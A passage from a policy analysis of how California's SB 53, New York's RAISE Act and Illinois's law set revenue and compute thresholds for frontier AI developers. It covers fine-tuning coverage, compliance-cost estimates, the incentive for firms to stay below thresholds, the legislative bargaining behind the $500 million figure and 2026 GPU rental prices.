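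Later changes to SB 53 did not help the smallest of these developers. Under the July amendments, a developer with revenue of $50 million had no duties, because the bill covered only large developers. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million and created the lower tier (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The $50 million developer now had to publish transparency reports and report incidents, while a developer with revenue of $300 million went from the full duties to the lighter ones. The change therefore favoured companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, few of which most people would call small startups.

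The September version also dropped the annual independent audits that the July amendments would have required from 2030, and it cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators widened the exemption from the heavier duties while also making those duties lighter, and the needs of small firms alone do not easily explain both changes.

### Firms that fine-tune other companies' models

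Most small AI companies pay for access to another company's model, or download one and adapt it, rather than train a large model from scratch. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's amended act. The firm's list doesn't mention fine-tuning, on which the law is less clear.

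The uncertainty comes from two definitions in SB 53 that are hard to reconcile. A model's compute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition does not require the same developer to have trained the preceding model. But a frontier developer is someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, with a further condition on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". New York and Illinois copied this approach.

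Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. A startup then fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations, which costs about $18,000 on the base-case assumptions. On a cumulative reading, the original run counts towards the startup's total, so the startup has trained a frontier model and is a frontier developer. On an own-compute reading, the startup has used only 10^22 operations and has no obligations, even though the model it produced may meet the definition of a frontier model.

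The own-compute reading fits the text better. "The person has used" most naturally refers to computing that the person did or paid for. On the cumulative reading, those words would add little for a finished model, though "intends to use" would still be needed to cover a training run in progress. The cumulative reading also has strange results. A bank that spent $18,000 adapting a downloaded model would become a large frontier developer because of its banking revenue, and would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

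Published guidance tends to be cautious. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) treats the compute count as cumulative in both states but does not discuss whose computing counts. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate the cumulative compute. A startup often can't make that estimate because most leading developers do not publish their training compute.

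SB 1047 was clearer about fine-tuning. It did not count the original training run and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for the fine-tuning itself. The table compares the results, assuming that each startup has revenue of $30 million, the bank has revenue of $50 billion, and the downloaded model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, cumulative reading | SB 53, own-compute reading |
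|---|---|---|---|
| Startup fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Bank does the same | Not covered | Full duties | Not covered |
| Startup fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $88 million | Covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Startup fine-tunes the model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $210 million | Covered | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
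| One startup trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 | Probably neither covered | Second startup owes lighter duties | Neither covered |

On the own-compute reading, the last case has no frontier developer, because the finished model has passed 10^26 operations in total but neither startup has used that many itself. Two cooperating companies could use this gap deliberately. The affiliate rule would not close it even if they had the same owner, because that rule adds up revenue, not compute.

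California's drafters were probably thinking of the simpler case of a developer that improves its own model by reinforcement learning after the original training run, as developers increasingly do. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model on either reading, because it did all the computing itself. Without the cumulative clause, it could have argued that only the original run counted.

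The revenue condition helps small firms most under the cumulative reading. On that reading, thousands of ordinary startups could become frontier developers once companies release open-weight models above the compute threshold. The revenue condition would then spare them the heavier duties, as the committee said, but not the lighter ones. A court is less likely to adopt this reading than the own-compute reading, under which the compute threshold already excludes these startups.

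The question seems to have little practical effect for now. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were all trained with less than a tenth of the threshold, so fine-tuning one of them would have to use more than 9 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26 on either reading.

### What compliance costs

The closest published estimate is for New York's original bill. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers, reported in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The highest first-year estimate is less than the annual hours of one and a half full-time jobs.

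This evidence is weak because the language models had no compliance records to work from, and their estimates for later years differed by a factor of nearly six. The bill Rinehart described also required outside audits and banned unreasonably risky releases, and New York's amended act does neither. But New York later added a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs, which his estimate does not cover.

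A federal rule proposed by the Commerce Department in 2024 would have required developers of large models to report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety test results (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with no changes. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the department's estimate that compliance would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

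Three trade associations told the department that its figure was much too low. The chief executive of a payments company gave a trade publication a range of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Estimates from the three language models Rinehart used ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He concluded that official estimates are probably too optimistic, but one model's estimate was below the official figure. He also cited a federal review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found large errors in both directions.

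The table converts the hours to dollars with two rates from Rinehart's article. The lower rate, $56.40 an hour, blends the pay of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, and economists used it to estimate the cost of a California privacy rule. The higher rate, $395, is a contract rate for software engineers and is probably too high for most of this work.

| Estimate | Annual cost | Share of $50 million revenue | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $5,000 million revenue |
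|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, 333 hours at $56.40 | $19,000 | 0.04% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| Original New York bill, first year, 1,070 hours at $56.40 | $60,000 | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.0012% |
| Original New York bill, later years, 1,600 hours at $395 | $630,000 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.013% |
| Federal reporting rule, payments executive's upper figure | $816,000 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| Original New York bill, first year, 2,810 hours at $395 | $1.1 million | 2.2% | 0.22% | 0.022% |

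For a developer with revenue of $50 million, a compliance cost of $1.1 million is 2.2 percent of revenue, which would matter to an ordinary business. But if that developer has trained a frontier model, it has probably spent about $175 million on a single run, over three times its annual sales, and $1.1 million is about 0.6 percent of the cost of the run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues more generally that an organisation's ability to handle regulation tends to rise with its computing resources, so compliance would be a small fraction of development cost. That seems right for frontier developers at current prices.

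The exemption also saves less than these totals, because exempt developers still owe the lighter duties.

Estimates for the European Union's AI Act look much more alarming. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports figures as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17 percent of development cost, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both. The two figures can't both describe a frontier model, because €400,000 is 17 percent of about €2.4 million, a small fraction of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. For a $175 million run, 17 percent would be about $30 million. The percentage may be realistic for a small company with a modest product, but applying it to SB 53 would greatly overstate the burden.

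None of these figures includes the full cost of making a model safer. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the amended New York act explicitly requires any particular test. A large developer must follow its own published framework, so its costs depend partly on what it promises. A developer that promises months of outside testing and a highly secure data centre could spend many times the amounts in the table. A small developer in the upper tier could promise less, but its framework would still have to cover all ten required subjects.

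Outside audits are harder to scale down. An auditor has to learn how a developer works even if the developer has few customers, so the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. The case for an exemption is therefore stronger in Illinois than in California, although both states use the same $500 million figure. New York's assessment could also be a burden for a small developer. The $500,000 share in the earlier example is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but 1 percent for one with $50 million.

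### When lighter rules for small firms make sense

Economists' standard argument for exempting small firms is that some compliance costs are fixed, so they are a heavier burden on smaller businesses. Writing a safety plan might cost $500,000 whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. William Brock and David Evans analysed lighter rules for smaller firms in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), and the law professor Steven Bradford examined exemptions in *Does Size Matter?* (2004).

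Suppose compliance costs a fixed amount F, and the rule prevents harm worth a fraction b of a company's revenue R. The benefit exceeds the cost only when

b × R > F, or R > F ÷ b.

If compliance costs a company $1 million and prevents harm worth 0.1 percent of its revenue, exempting companies with revenue below $1 billion saves more in compliance costs than it adds in harm. This reasoning works well for restaurant inspections, since a restaurant with few customers can make only a few people sick.

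It works less well for harms such as a model's help with a biological weapon. If the expected harm does not rise with a developer's revenue, the rule's benefit is also fixed, so comparing it with F gives the same answer for every developer.

The duties would have to reduce risk only slightly to justify their cost. One of the act's criteria for a catastrophe is more than $1 billion in property damage. At the table's highest cost of $1.1 million, the duties would break even if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.11 percentage points. At $60,000, a reduction of 0.006 points would be enough. Nobody knows whether publishing a framework reduces the risk by either amount. But if it does at a large developer, it could plausibly do the same at a well-funded laboratory with no sales. If publishing a framework doesn't reduce the risk enough even at a large developer, the problem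 is with the duties themselves.

This calculation may omit some benefits of an exemption. A startup's founders may handle compliance themselves, and an hour of their time may be worth far more than $395. New developers can also push established ones to lower prices or try different safety methods. These are reasonable arguments for lighter rules during a developer's first year or two, but they do not justify giving the same relief to a ten-year-old laboratory with billions in the bank.

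### Whether developers would stay below $500 million

A size threshold can give companies a reason to stay small. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many employment rules begin at 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees, a pattern economists call bunching, and a sharp drop at 50. They compared the actual distribution of firms with the one a model predicts without the rules, and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages are slow to adjust and 1.3 percent if they adjust fully.

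A French employer might stop at 49 workers because a tax of 2.3 percent on the wages of 50 people equals more than one worker's pay. The fiftieth worker would in effect cost more than twice the normal wage.

The incentive at $500 million of revenue is much weaker. A developer that turns away sales to stay below the threshold loses the profit on those sales. If m is the share of each extra dollar of revenue that it keeps as profit, staying below makes sense only when its revenue would otherwise have been less than

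$500 million + F ÷ m.

If the duties cost $1.1 million (F) and half of each additional dollar of revenue is profit (m), stopping at $500 million is more profitable only for a developer whose revenue would otherwise be below $502.2 million. A developer on course for $503 million would lose $1.5 million in profit by stopping, which is more than the duties cost. The $2.2 million range is less than two days of sales for a company of that size. If the duties cost ten times as much, the limit would rise only to $522 million.

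Growth makes bunching even less likely. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold from 2024 to 2025, from below the threshold to far above it. A similar company would have to give up nearly all its growth to stay in the lower tier. A developer that placed a very high value on secrecy might do so to avoid the upper tier's disclosures. But with a profit share of one half, it would have to value that secrecy at nearly $50 million a year to justify giving up $100 million in sales.

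To stay below the revenue threshold, a developer would find it cheaper to change its accounts than to turn away customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how the cost of European compliance gives companies a reason to avoid the requirements while obeying the letter of the law. SB 53's affiliate rule stops a developer from dividing revenue among companies with the same owner. The developer could still sell through an independent cloud company and count only its own share, if that accounting treatment is valid. If the cloud company keeps a fifth, as in the earlier example, this would work only while customers pay no more than $625 million. A developer could also delay a contract from December to January, which might postpone the full duties by a year.

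Bunching may be more likely at the compute threshold. A developer can control the length of a training run much more precisely than its sales, and it might lose little capability by stopping at 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26. If it has no other frontier model, it would owe neither the full duties nor the lighter ones. The cumulative clause makes this harder because later reinforcement learning also counts. Competition also pushes developers to train well beyond the threshold, as xAI apparently did with Grok-3. The French researchers could examine very large numbers of firms, but there are too few frontier developers for a statistical study to detect bunching at either threshold. A regulator would have to look at individual companies' accounts and training records.

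## How the figures were negotiated

The $500 million figure now in three state laws comes from amendments that California legislators made in early September 2025. A committee analysis lists it among concessions to opponents, which is good evidence that it was negotiated. But nobody on the record gave a calculation to justify choosing $500 million over $100 million, and the largest coalition of trade groups objected to judging developers by their size at all. New York's governor then insisted on California's text, which brought the figure into New York's law.

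### SB 1047 in 2024

In April 2024, SB 1047 had no financial test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, and a coalition of other industry associations opposed it.

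After the Senate passed the bill, Wiener removed the similar-performance clause and added the condition that the computing cost more than $100 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this change "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

He objected mainly to how the new definition's coverage would change over time. As he described it, the old clause compared a model with what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. As training methods improved, developers would reach that level with less computing, so the bill would have covered cheaper models each year. A cost condition has the opposite effect, since falling prices let a developer buy more computing before the bill applies.

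Mowshowitz expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that year, citing a rough estimate of $70 million by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Under the base-case assumptions used earlier, that estimate implies a price of about $1 per chip-hour, which Cheah reported only for small blocks sold at auction. The condition probably mattered less in 2024 than Mowshowitz feared.

He also thought the practical loss might be small, since the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and the earlier bill already exempted developers from most duties if their models were no more capable than existing models that lacked hazardous capabilities. That exemption was hard to explain, and he complained that opponents misrepresented it. With a dollar figure, supporters could simply reply that the bill didn't apply to anyone spending less than $100 million on a model. Governor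 Newsom still vetoed the bill.

The same amendments shifted responsibility for a fine-tuned model to whoever fine-tuned it, once the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold was 10^26. Mowshowitz welcomed the change as a repair. Legislators later replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which a startup could check without knowing how much compute the original developer had used.

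It is unclear who asked for the $100 million condition. Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims about the bill, but named no company or association that had proposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies later described it as a threshold that SB 1047 had "attempted" and cautioned legislators against using it again. They are therefore unlikely to have proposed it, although they could have disliked the test and still preferred a bill that covered fewer models. Wiener may have chosen the figure himself to answer the complaints about startups. This is an inference from timing, since the Assembly committee used the figure to answer those complaints in June.

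### The first revenue figure in SB 53

SB 53 also had no revenue condition at the start of summer 2025. As amended on 8 July, it applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that this would put "no burden on smaller companies". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue condition anyway at its hearing on 16 July.

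The committee credited the $100 million figure to Anthropic, which had published a proposal for a transparency framework on 7 July. The committee gave no calculation of its own. The figure therefore came from a company that the law would regulate. It did not exempt Anthropic, whose 2024 revenue was well above $100 million.

Anthropic had an interest in having the bill cover its competitors. In its later letter of support, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, and warned that without a law, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A developer with that worry would want a threshold low enough to include its rivals.

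The opponents' letters in the July analysis did not ask for a revenue condition. The Chamber of Progress objected to an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", saying that it could miss small but dangerous models and that it ignored changes in the price of computing. The 8 July text had no cost threshold, so the group may have kept this complaint from an earlier version.

The Chamber of Commerce coalition wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size". It argued that a size threshold burdens large models that are safe and misses small ones that are dangerous. It gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. The coalition asked for a definition based on advanced capabilities, but legislators instead added a second condition about the developer's size.

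### The rise to $500 million

By September, legislators had narrowed the bill in at least thirteen ways "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's list includes the higher revenue figure and the removal of independent audits and of the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The coalition had set out its demands in a letter of 12 July, so readers can check which of these changes it had asked for.

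| Change by September 2025 | What the coalition wrote in July |
|---|---|
| Attorney General lost the power to redefine covered developers | Objected to giving the Attorney General that decision |
| Contractors lost the whistleblower protections | Objected to treating contractors as employees |
| Reasonable statements made in good faith no longer count as false statements | Asked for a ban limited to intentional, or at least reckless, statements |
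| A catastrophe must arise from a single incident | Objected to the words "scheme, or course of conduct" |
| Risks from publicly available information and lawful federal activity no longer count | Asked for similar exclusions |
| Revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million | Asked for a focus on model risk instead of developer size |

The first five rows look like ordinary bargaining, but the last does not, at least with this coalition. Its July letter predates the revenue condition, so the coalition could not have asked for a higher figure then. But when it wrote again after the September amendments, it repeated its objection to judging developers by size and said that the bill ignored risky models from small companies.

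For support, the coalition quoted a warning from the governor's working group that thresholds based on a developer's size may "inadvertently ignore key players". The group had also warned that such thresholds could cover established companies from other industries that were only exploring AI. However, the group also suggested exempting small businesses, so its report does not fully support the coalition's position.

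The coalition overstated its case when it said the bill covered a model only if its developer had at least $500 million in revenue. The September text put lighter duties on every other frontier developer. The coalition's members include large technology companies, which benefit if smaller rivals must meet the same requirements, and in a July letter the coalition had urged legislators not to grant competitive advantages. Its argument may still be right, since Moonshot and Z.ai have built capable models with far less computing power than the threshold.

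If this coalition did not ask for $500 million, someone else probably did. The committee does not attribute the change to any particular group. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill in September. Either could have asked for the change privately, as could the governor's staff or a company with revenue between the two figures.

Anthropic is an unlikely candidate because its revenue for the first half of 2025 was already more than twice the new threshold, so it would be a large frontier developer under either figure when the act took effect in 2026. In its support letter, Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, which it called "less likely to develop powerful models". This is the clearest argument in the stakeholders' letters that company size is related to risk. But it only weakly supports the revenue condition, because a company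 that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has probably already developed a powerful one.

The higher revenue threshold may have been part of a trade. The same amendments created the lower tier, so developers below the threshold were no longer exempt from the whole law. The committee explained that the tiers put stricter duties on better-resourced developers and kept baseline duties for all the others. This partly answered the complaint about small developers, and it would have made a higher threshold easier for the bill's supporters to accept. But the committee does not describe such a trade, so this too is an inference.

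Two other changes probably mattered more than the revenue figure. Under the July version, a company that trained one model with more than 10^26 operations became a large developer. Its safety protocol then had to cover its other foundation models or explain why they posed no material risk. The September version limited these duties to frontier models, so a large company's distilled models can fall outside the act.

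The choice of figure also became more important when the Attorney General's power to change the definition was removed. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have adopted a new definition of "large developer" by 2027 and revised it every year, so $100 million would have been a starting point. The $500 million figure instead stays in force until the legislature changes it.

Legislators had little time to study the new figure. The amendments are dated 5 September, the committee held its hearing on 11 September and the Senate gave final approval on 13 September. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

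### Governor Hochul's condition for signing

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 with its training-cost tests intact, and the governor had until December to act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that New York governors can negotiate chapter amendments. The governor signs the original bill in return for a promise that legislators will pass a second one with the agreed changes. Because the alternative is usually a veto, this gives the governor a lot of power over details that the legislature has already settled.

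Hochul used it to propose replacing almost the entire bill. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Issie Lapowsky cited two people who had read the governor's draft and said it struck the whole text and substituted SB 53 with minimal changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same from people who had seen the document. According to City & State (2025), the two sides at first seemed to reach a stalemate, and Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused the California text.

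Hochul signed on 19 December, after a compromise with the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new oversight office. Hochul wanted a flat maximum penalty of $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but the final text allows $3 million for repeat violations. Neither Davis Wright Tremaine nor MultiState reports any counter-offer on the revenue threshold. New York adopted California's threshold unchanged, and legislators seem to have used their bargaining power on other provisions.

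In her approval memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The agreed changes, which she described as "certain clarifications", included standardised criteria for safety frameworks, the reporting deadline, a provision for incidents involving models that someone else had modified, and the new office. The passages quoted in these two sources do not mention revenue, training costs or small companies.

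A ban on "unreasonable" risk lacks specificity, and perhaps so does a cost test that depends on an average cloud price. But that does not explain why a developer's revenue should replace its spending, because the original bill also gave exact dollar figures. Hochul gave a reason that fits the change better in her announcement, where she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

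The sponsors had cared most about what developers must do. When Bores introduced the bill, he listed four requirements: a safety plan, outside review of the plan, protection for employees who report risks, and disclosure of major incidents. Legislators dropped the outside review and employee protections before passage, but the safety plan and incident disclosure survived the negotiation with Hochul. Senator Gounardes welcomed the result in the New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which emphasised that large developers would have to write, publish and follow safety plans.

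Lapowsky made the main criticism of the new threshold before the signing. She pointed out that the RAISE Act's major provisions would have covered developers that had built powerful models but did not yet have substantial revenue, and that Hochul's text exempted them from those provisions. This is correct, although such developers still owe the lighter duties. MultiState was less concerned and concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That matches the published estimates, which include no low-revenue developer above 10^26 operations.

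Lapowsky's sources also objected to the loss of the distillation clause, meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one said. This was an exaggeration, because DeepSeek probably would not have met the original act's condition on total spending, given the estimated cost of its models.

### Lobbying in New York

Startup investors spent heavily against the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores the week Hochul's draft became public, saying the act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". In the statements Lapowsky quotes, opponents attack the bill as a whole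 and don't mention either financial test.

One of her sources thought the fund had scared the governor, but called this a "gut reaction". Hochul's spokesperson said that donations do not influence her decisions. Bores, on the other side, had also recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. The timing is consistent with lobbying having produced the rewrite, and *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also attributes the changes partly to industry pressure. But pressure to weaken the bill is not evidence that anyone asked for a revenue test.

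According to Lapowsky's sources, the local trade association Tech:NYC had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, and Hochul's draft went further than the association had pushed for. After the signing, Tech:NYC thanked the governor and wrote that "coordination matters". This is consistent with a group that would have accepted either text and valued agreement between the states.

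### Whether any analysis yields $500 million

The July analysis names a source for the $100 million figure, but the September analysis does not even name one for $500 million. The committee did not estimate how many developers had revenue between the two figures, or compare the cost of the heavier duties with what those developers could afford.

Calculating a threshold with the earlier formula for a fixed compliance cost would have required an estimate of the harm the duties prevent, as a fraction of a developer's revenue. If the duties cost $1.1 million a year, a $500 million threshold is right only if this fraction is about 0.22 percent, and a $100 million threshold only if it is about 1.1 percent. Nobody in the legislative record offers an estimate of the fraction, and for catastrophic harms there is little reason to think it is the same for every developer.

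Few people may have expected the choice to matter, which would help explain the lack of analysis. No known developer above 10^26 operations had revenue between $100 million and $500 million in 2025, the first year that counts under SB 53. Supporters could offer the higher figure without excluding any company they had in mind, and opponents could count it as a concession. This would explain why the figure changed so easily. Neither side had to defend the number against a real case, which is a reason not to read much into it.

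### Agreement between states

California had already chosen $500 million, which gave New York and Illinois a reason to use the same figure. Under one definition, a developer has to work out its status only once. If New York had kept its original tests, a developer would have had to settle on an average cloud price to determine its status there and calculate its revenue to determine its status in California.

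Matching definitions also keep one large state's requirements from undoing another state's exemptions. Suppose a startup with $30 million in revenue has spent $300 million on a frontier model. New York's original act would have required it to have a full safety protocol to release the model there. It would probably have released the same model in California, so California's lighter tier would have saved it little work.

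There was also a political reason. Hochul signed a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. In the order, Trump complained of "50 discordant" state standards. That complaint is weaker when two large states have nearly the same law, and some people had already suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard.

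These are good reasons for New York to copy California's definitions, but Hochul did not pursue uniformity very far. New York has its own reporting deadline, filings and fee, which create extra and sometimes recurring work for developers. Most developers would need little work by comparison to check whether they count as large under a second test, since a company with billions of dollars in revenue and several expensive models would qualify under either test.

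The argument applies equally to any figure. If California had stayed at $100 million, New York and Illinois would have had the same reason to adopt that figure. Three states' use of $500 million is therefore not independent support for it.

Uniformity also has a drawback. Lapowsky observed that a copy of SB 53 in New York would be largely redundant, because large developers already owed the same duties in California, and that its main effect would be to let New York's attorney general punish violations too. With its original spending test, New York could have imposed full duties on well-funded developers that California had left in the lower tier.

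## What happens to the tests as costs fall and revenues grow

If SB 1047 had become law, its $100 million cost condition would eventually have exempted larger and larger training runs as computing became cheaper. By late 2026 this would not yet have happened for ordinary 16-bit training, because demand for AI chips had pushed up rental prices. SB 53's revenue condition has the opposite effect, covering more developers as their sales grow past $500 million. Better training methods probably matter more than either trend, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with far fewer operations. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is outside the laws, regardless of its cost or its developer's revenue.

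Four changes are under way at once, and they affect the conditions differently.

| Change | 10^26 operations | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operation gets cheaper | More developers can afford to pass it | The same run is less likely to meet it | No direct effect |
| A given capability needs fewer operations | Equally capable models fall below it | Equally capable models fall below it | No direct effect |
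| General prices rise | No direct effect | Easier to meet in New York's original act; SB 1047 adjusted for inflation | Easier to meet |
| AI revenues grow | More developers can afford to pass it | More developers can afford to pass it | More developers meet it |

### The compute line inside a dollar figure

Together, SB 1047's two conditions set a minimum size for the training runs it could cover:

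effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million × operations per dollar).

The price-performance of computing is the number of operations a dollar buys. In the 2024 base case, 10^26 operations cost $175 million, so the compute threshold was higher than the cost threshold.

Suppose price-performance improves by 35 percent a year. After t years the run costs $175 million ÷ 1.35^t, which reaches $100 million when

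t = ln(1.75) ÷ ln(1.35) ≈ 1.9 years.

Counting from autumn 2024, the effective threshold would start to rise in about August 2026, by 35 percent a year, without anyone amending the bill. Adjusting for inflation would have moved that date about a month earlier, because a first increase of 3 percent would have raised the dollar figure to $103 million in 2026.

The 35 percent comes from the longer history of chip prices. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar had doubled every 2.07 years (40 percent a year) for the graphics chips used in machine learning and every 2.46 years (33 percent a year) for graphics chips in general. The starting cost also matters. Foley & Lardner wrote in July 2024 that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. If that was right, the cost condition would have started to exempt models as soon as prices fell.

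More recent purchase prices suggest that costs are falling faster. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023 after inflation, or 45 percent before it, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Almost all of that growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If chip rental prices had fallen in step, 10^26 operations would have cost about $92 million in 2025, and the cost condition would already have been binding.

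But SB 1047 priced computing at cloud rents, and rents did something else.

### Rents in 2026

Rental prices for the H100, the chip in the base case, fell at first and then rose. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 but were back up to $2.35 by March 2026. Silicon Data's figures, reported in a Russian news article, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), show the price rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Under the 35 percent projection, the cost of 10^26 operations would have fallen to $100 million in August, but at $3 per chip-hour it was about $210 million.

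Newer chips did little to lower the cost of compute. If NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, it is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) gives median on-demand prices for November of $7.99 for the B200 and $3.92 for the H100. The B200 rented for about twice as much, so a dollar bought only about 12 percent more operations on it.

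The table applies the base-case method to these prices, with utilisation at 40 percent throughout and costs rounded to the nearest $5 million. The prices come from different kinds of index, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Chip and price | Price per chip-hour | 10^26 operations, 16-bit (millions) | 10^26 operations, 8-bit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2024 base case | $2.50 | $175 | $90 |
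| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $120 | $60 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 | $85 |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $190 | $95 |
| H100, advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | $250 | $125 |
| H100, on-demand median, November 2026 | $3.92 | $275 | $140 |
| B200, January 2026 | About $5.00 | $155 | $75 |
| B200, on-demand median, November 2026 | $7.99 | $245 | $125 |

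In the 16-bit column, the cost never falls below $100 million, even at the October 2025 low, so the compute condition would have stayed binding throughout the bill's first two years. For 8-bit training, the cost condition was binding at most of these prices, and the effective threshold both fell and rose. The same model, trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers, would have cost about $78 million in October 2025 and not been covered by the bill, but about a year later it would have cost about $125 million and been covered.

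The two October 2026 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which compared an index of actual deals with the median of 36 advertised rates. For an 8-bit run just over 10^26 operations, whether SB 1047 applies depends on which price is used, and the bill's phrase "average market prices" could mean either. New York's original act specified published prices, which suggests the higher, advertised rate.

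Prices also vary widely around the average. Sarı found on-demand listings for the H200, which has the same peak rate as the H100 and more memory, from $2.09 an hour at one provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. The same training run would cost about $147 million at the first price and $968 million at the second. Utilisation adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI allows for 20 to 60 percent in its forecasting work, and at the October transaction price the run would cost about $385 million at 20 percent and $128 million at 60 percent.

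A shortage almost certainly caused the increase. SemiAnalysis describes demand from coding agents and from image and video generation, together with a jump in memory chip prices that made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay them. AI laboratories renewed their leases on old H100s, and by March customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis arranges some of these rentals and sells price data, so it knows the market well but also has a financial interest in it. Other sources also report rising prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data, shared by Andreessen Horowitz, showing that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200. In October the cloud company Nebius raised its list prices by 17 to 21 percent, according to Asianet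 Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

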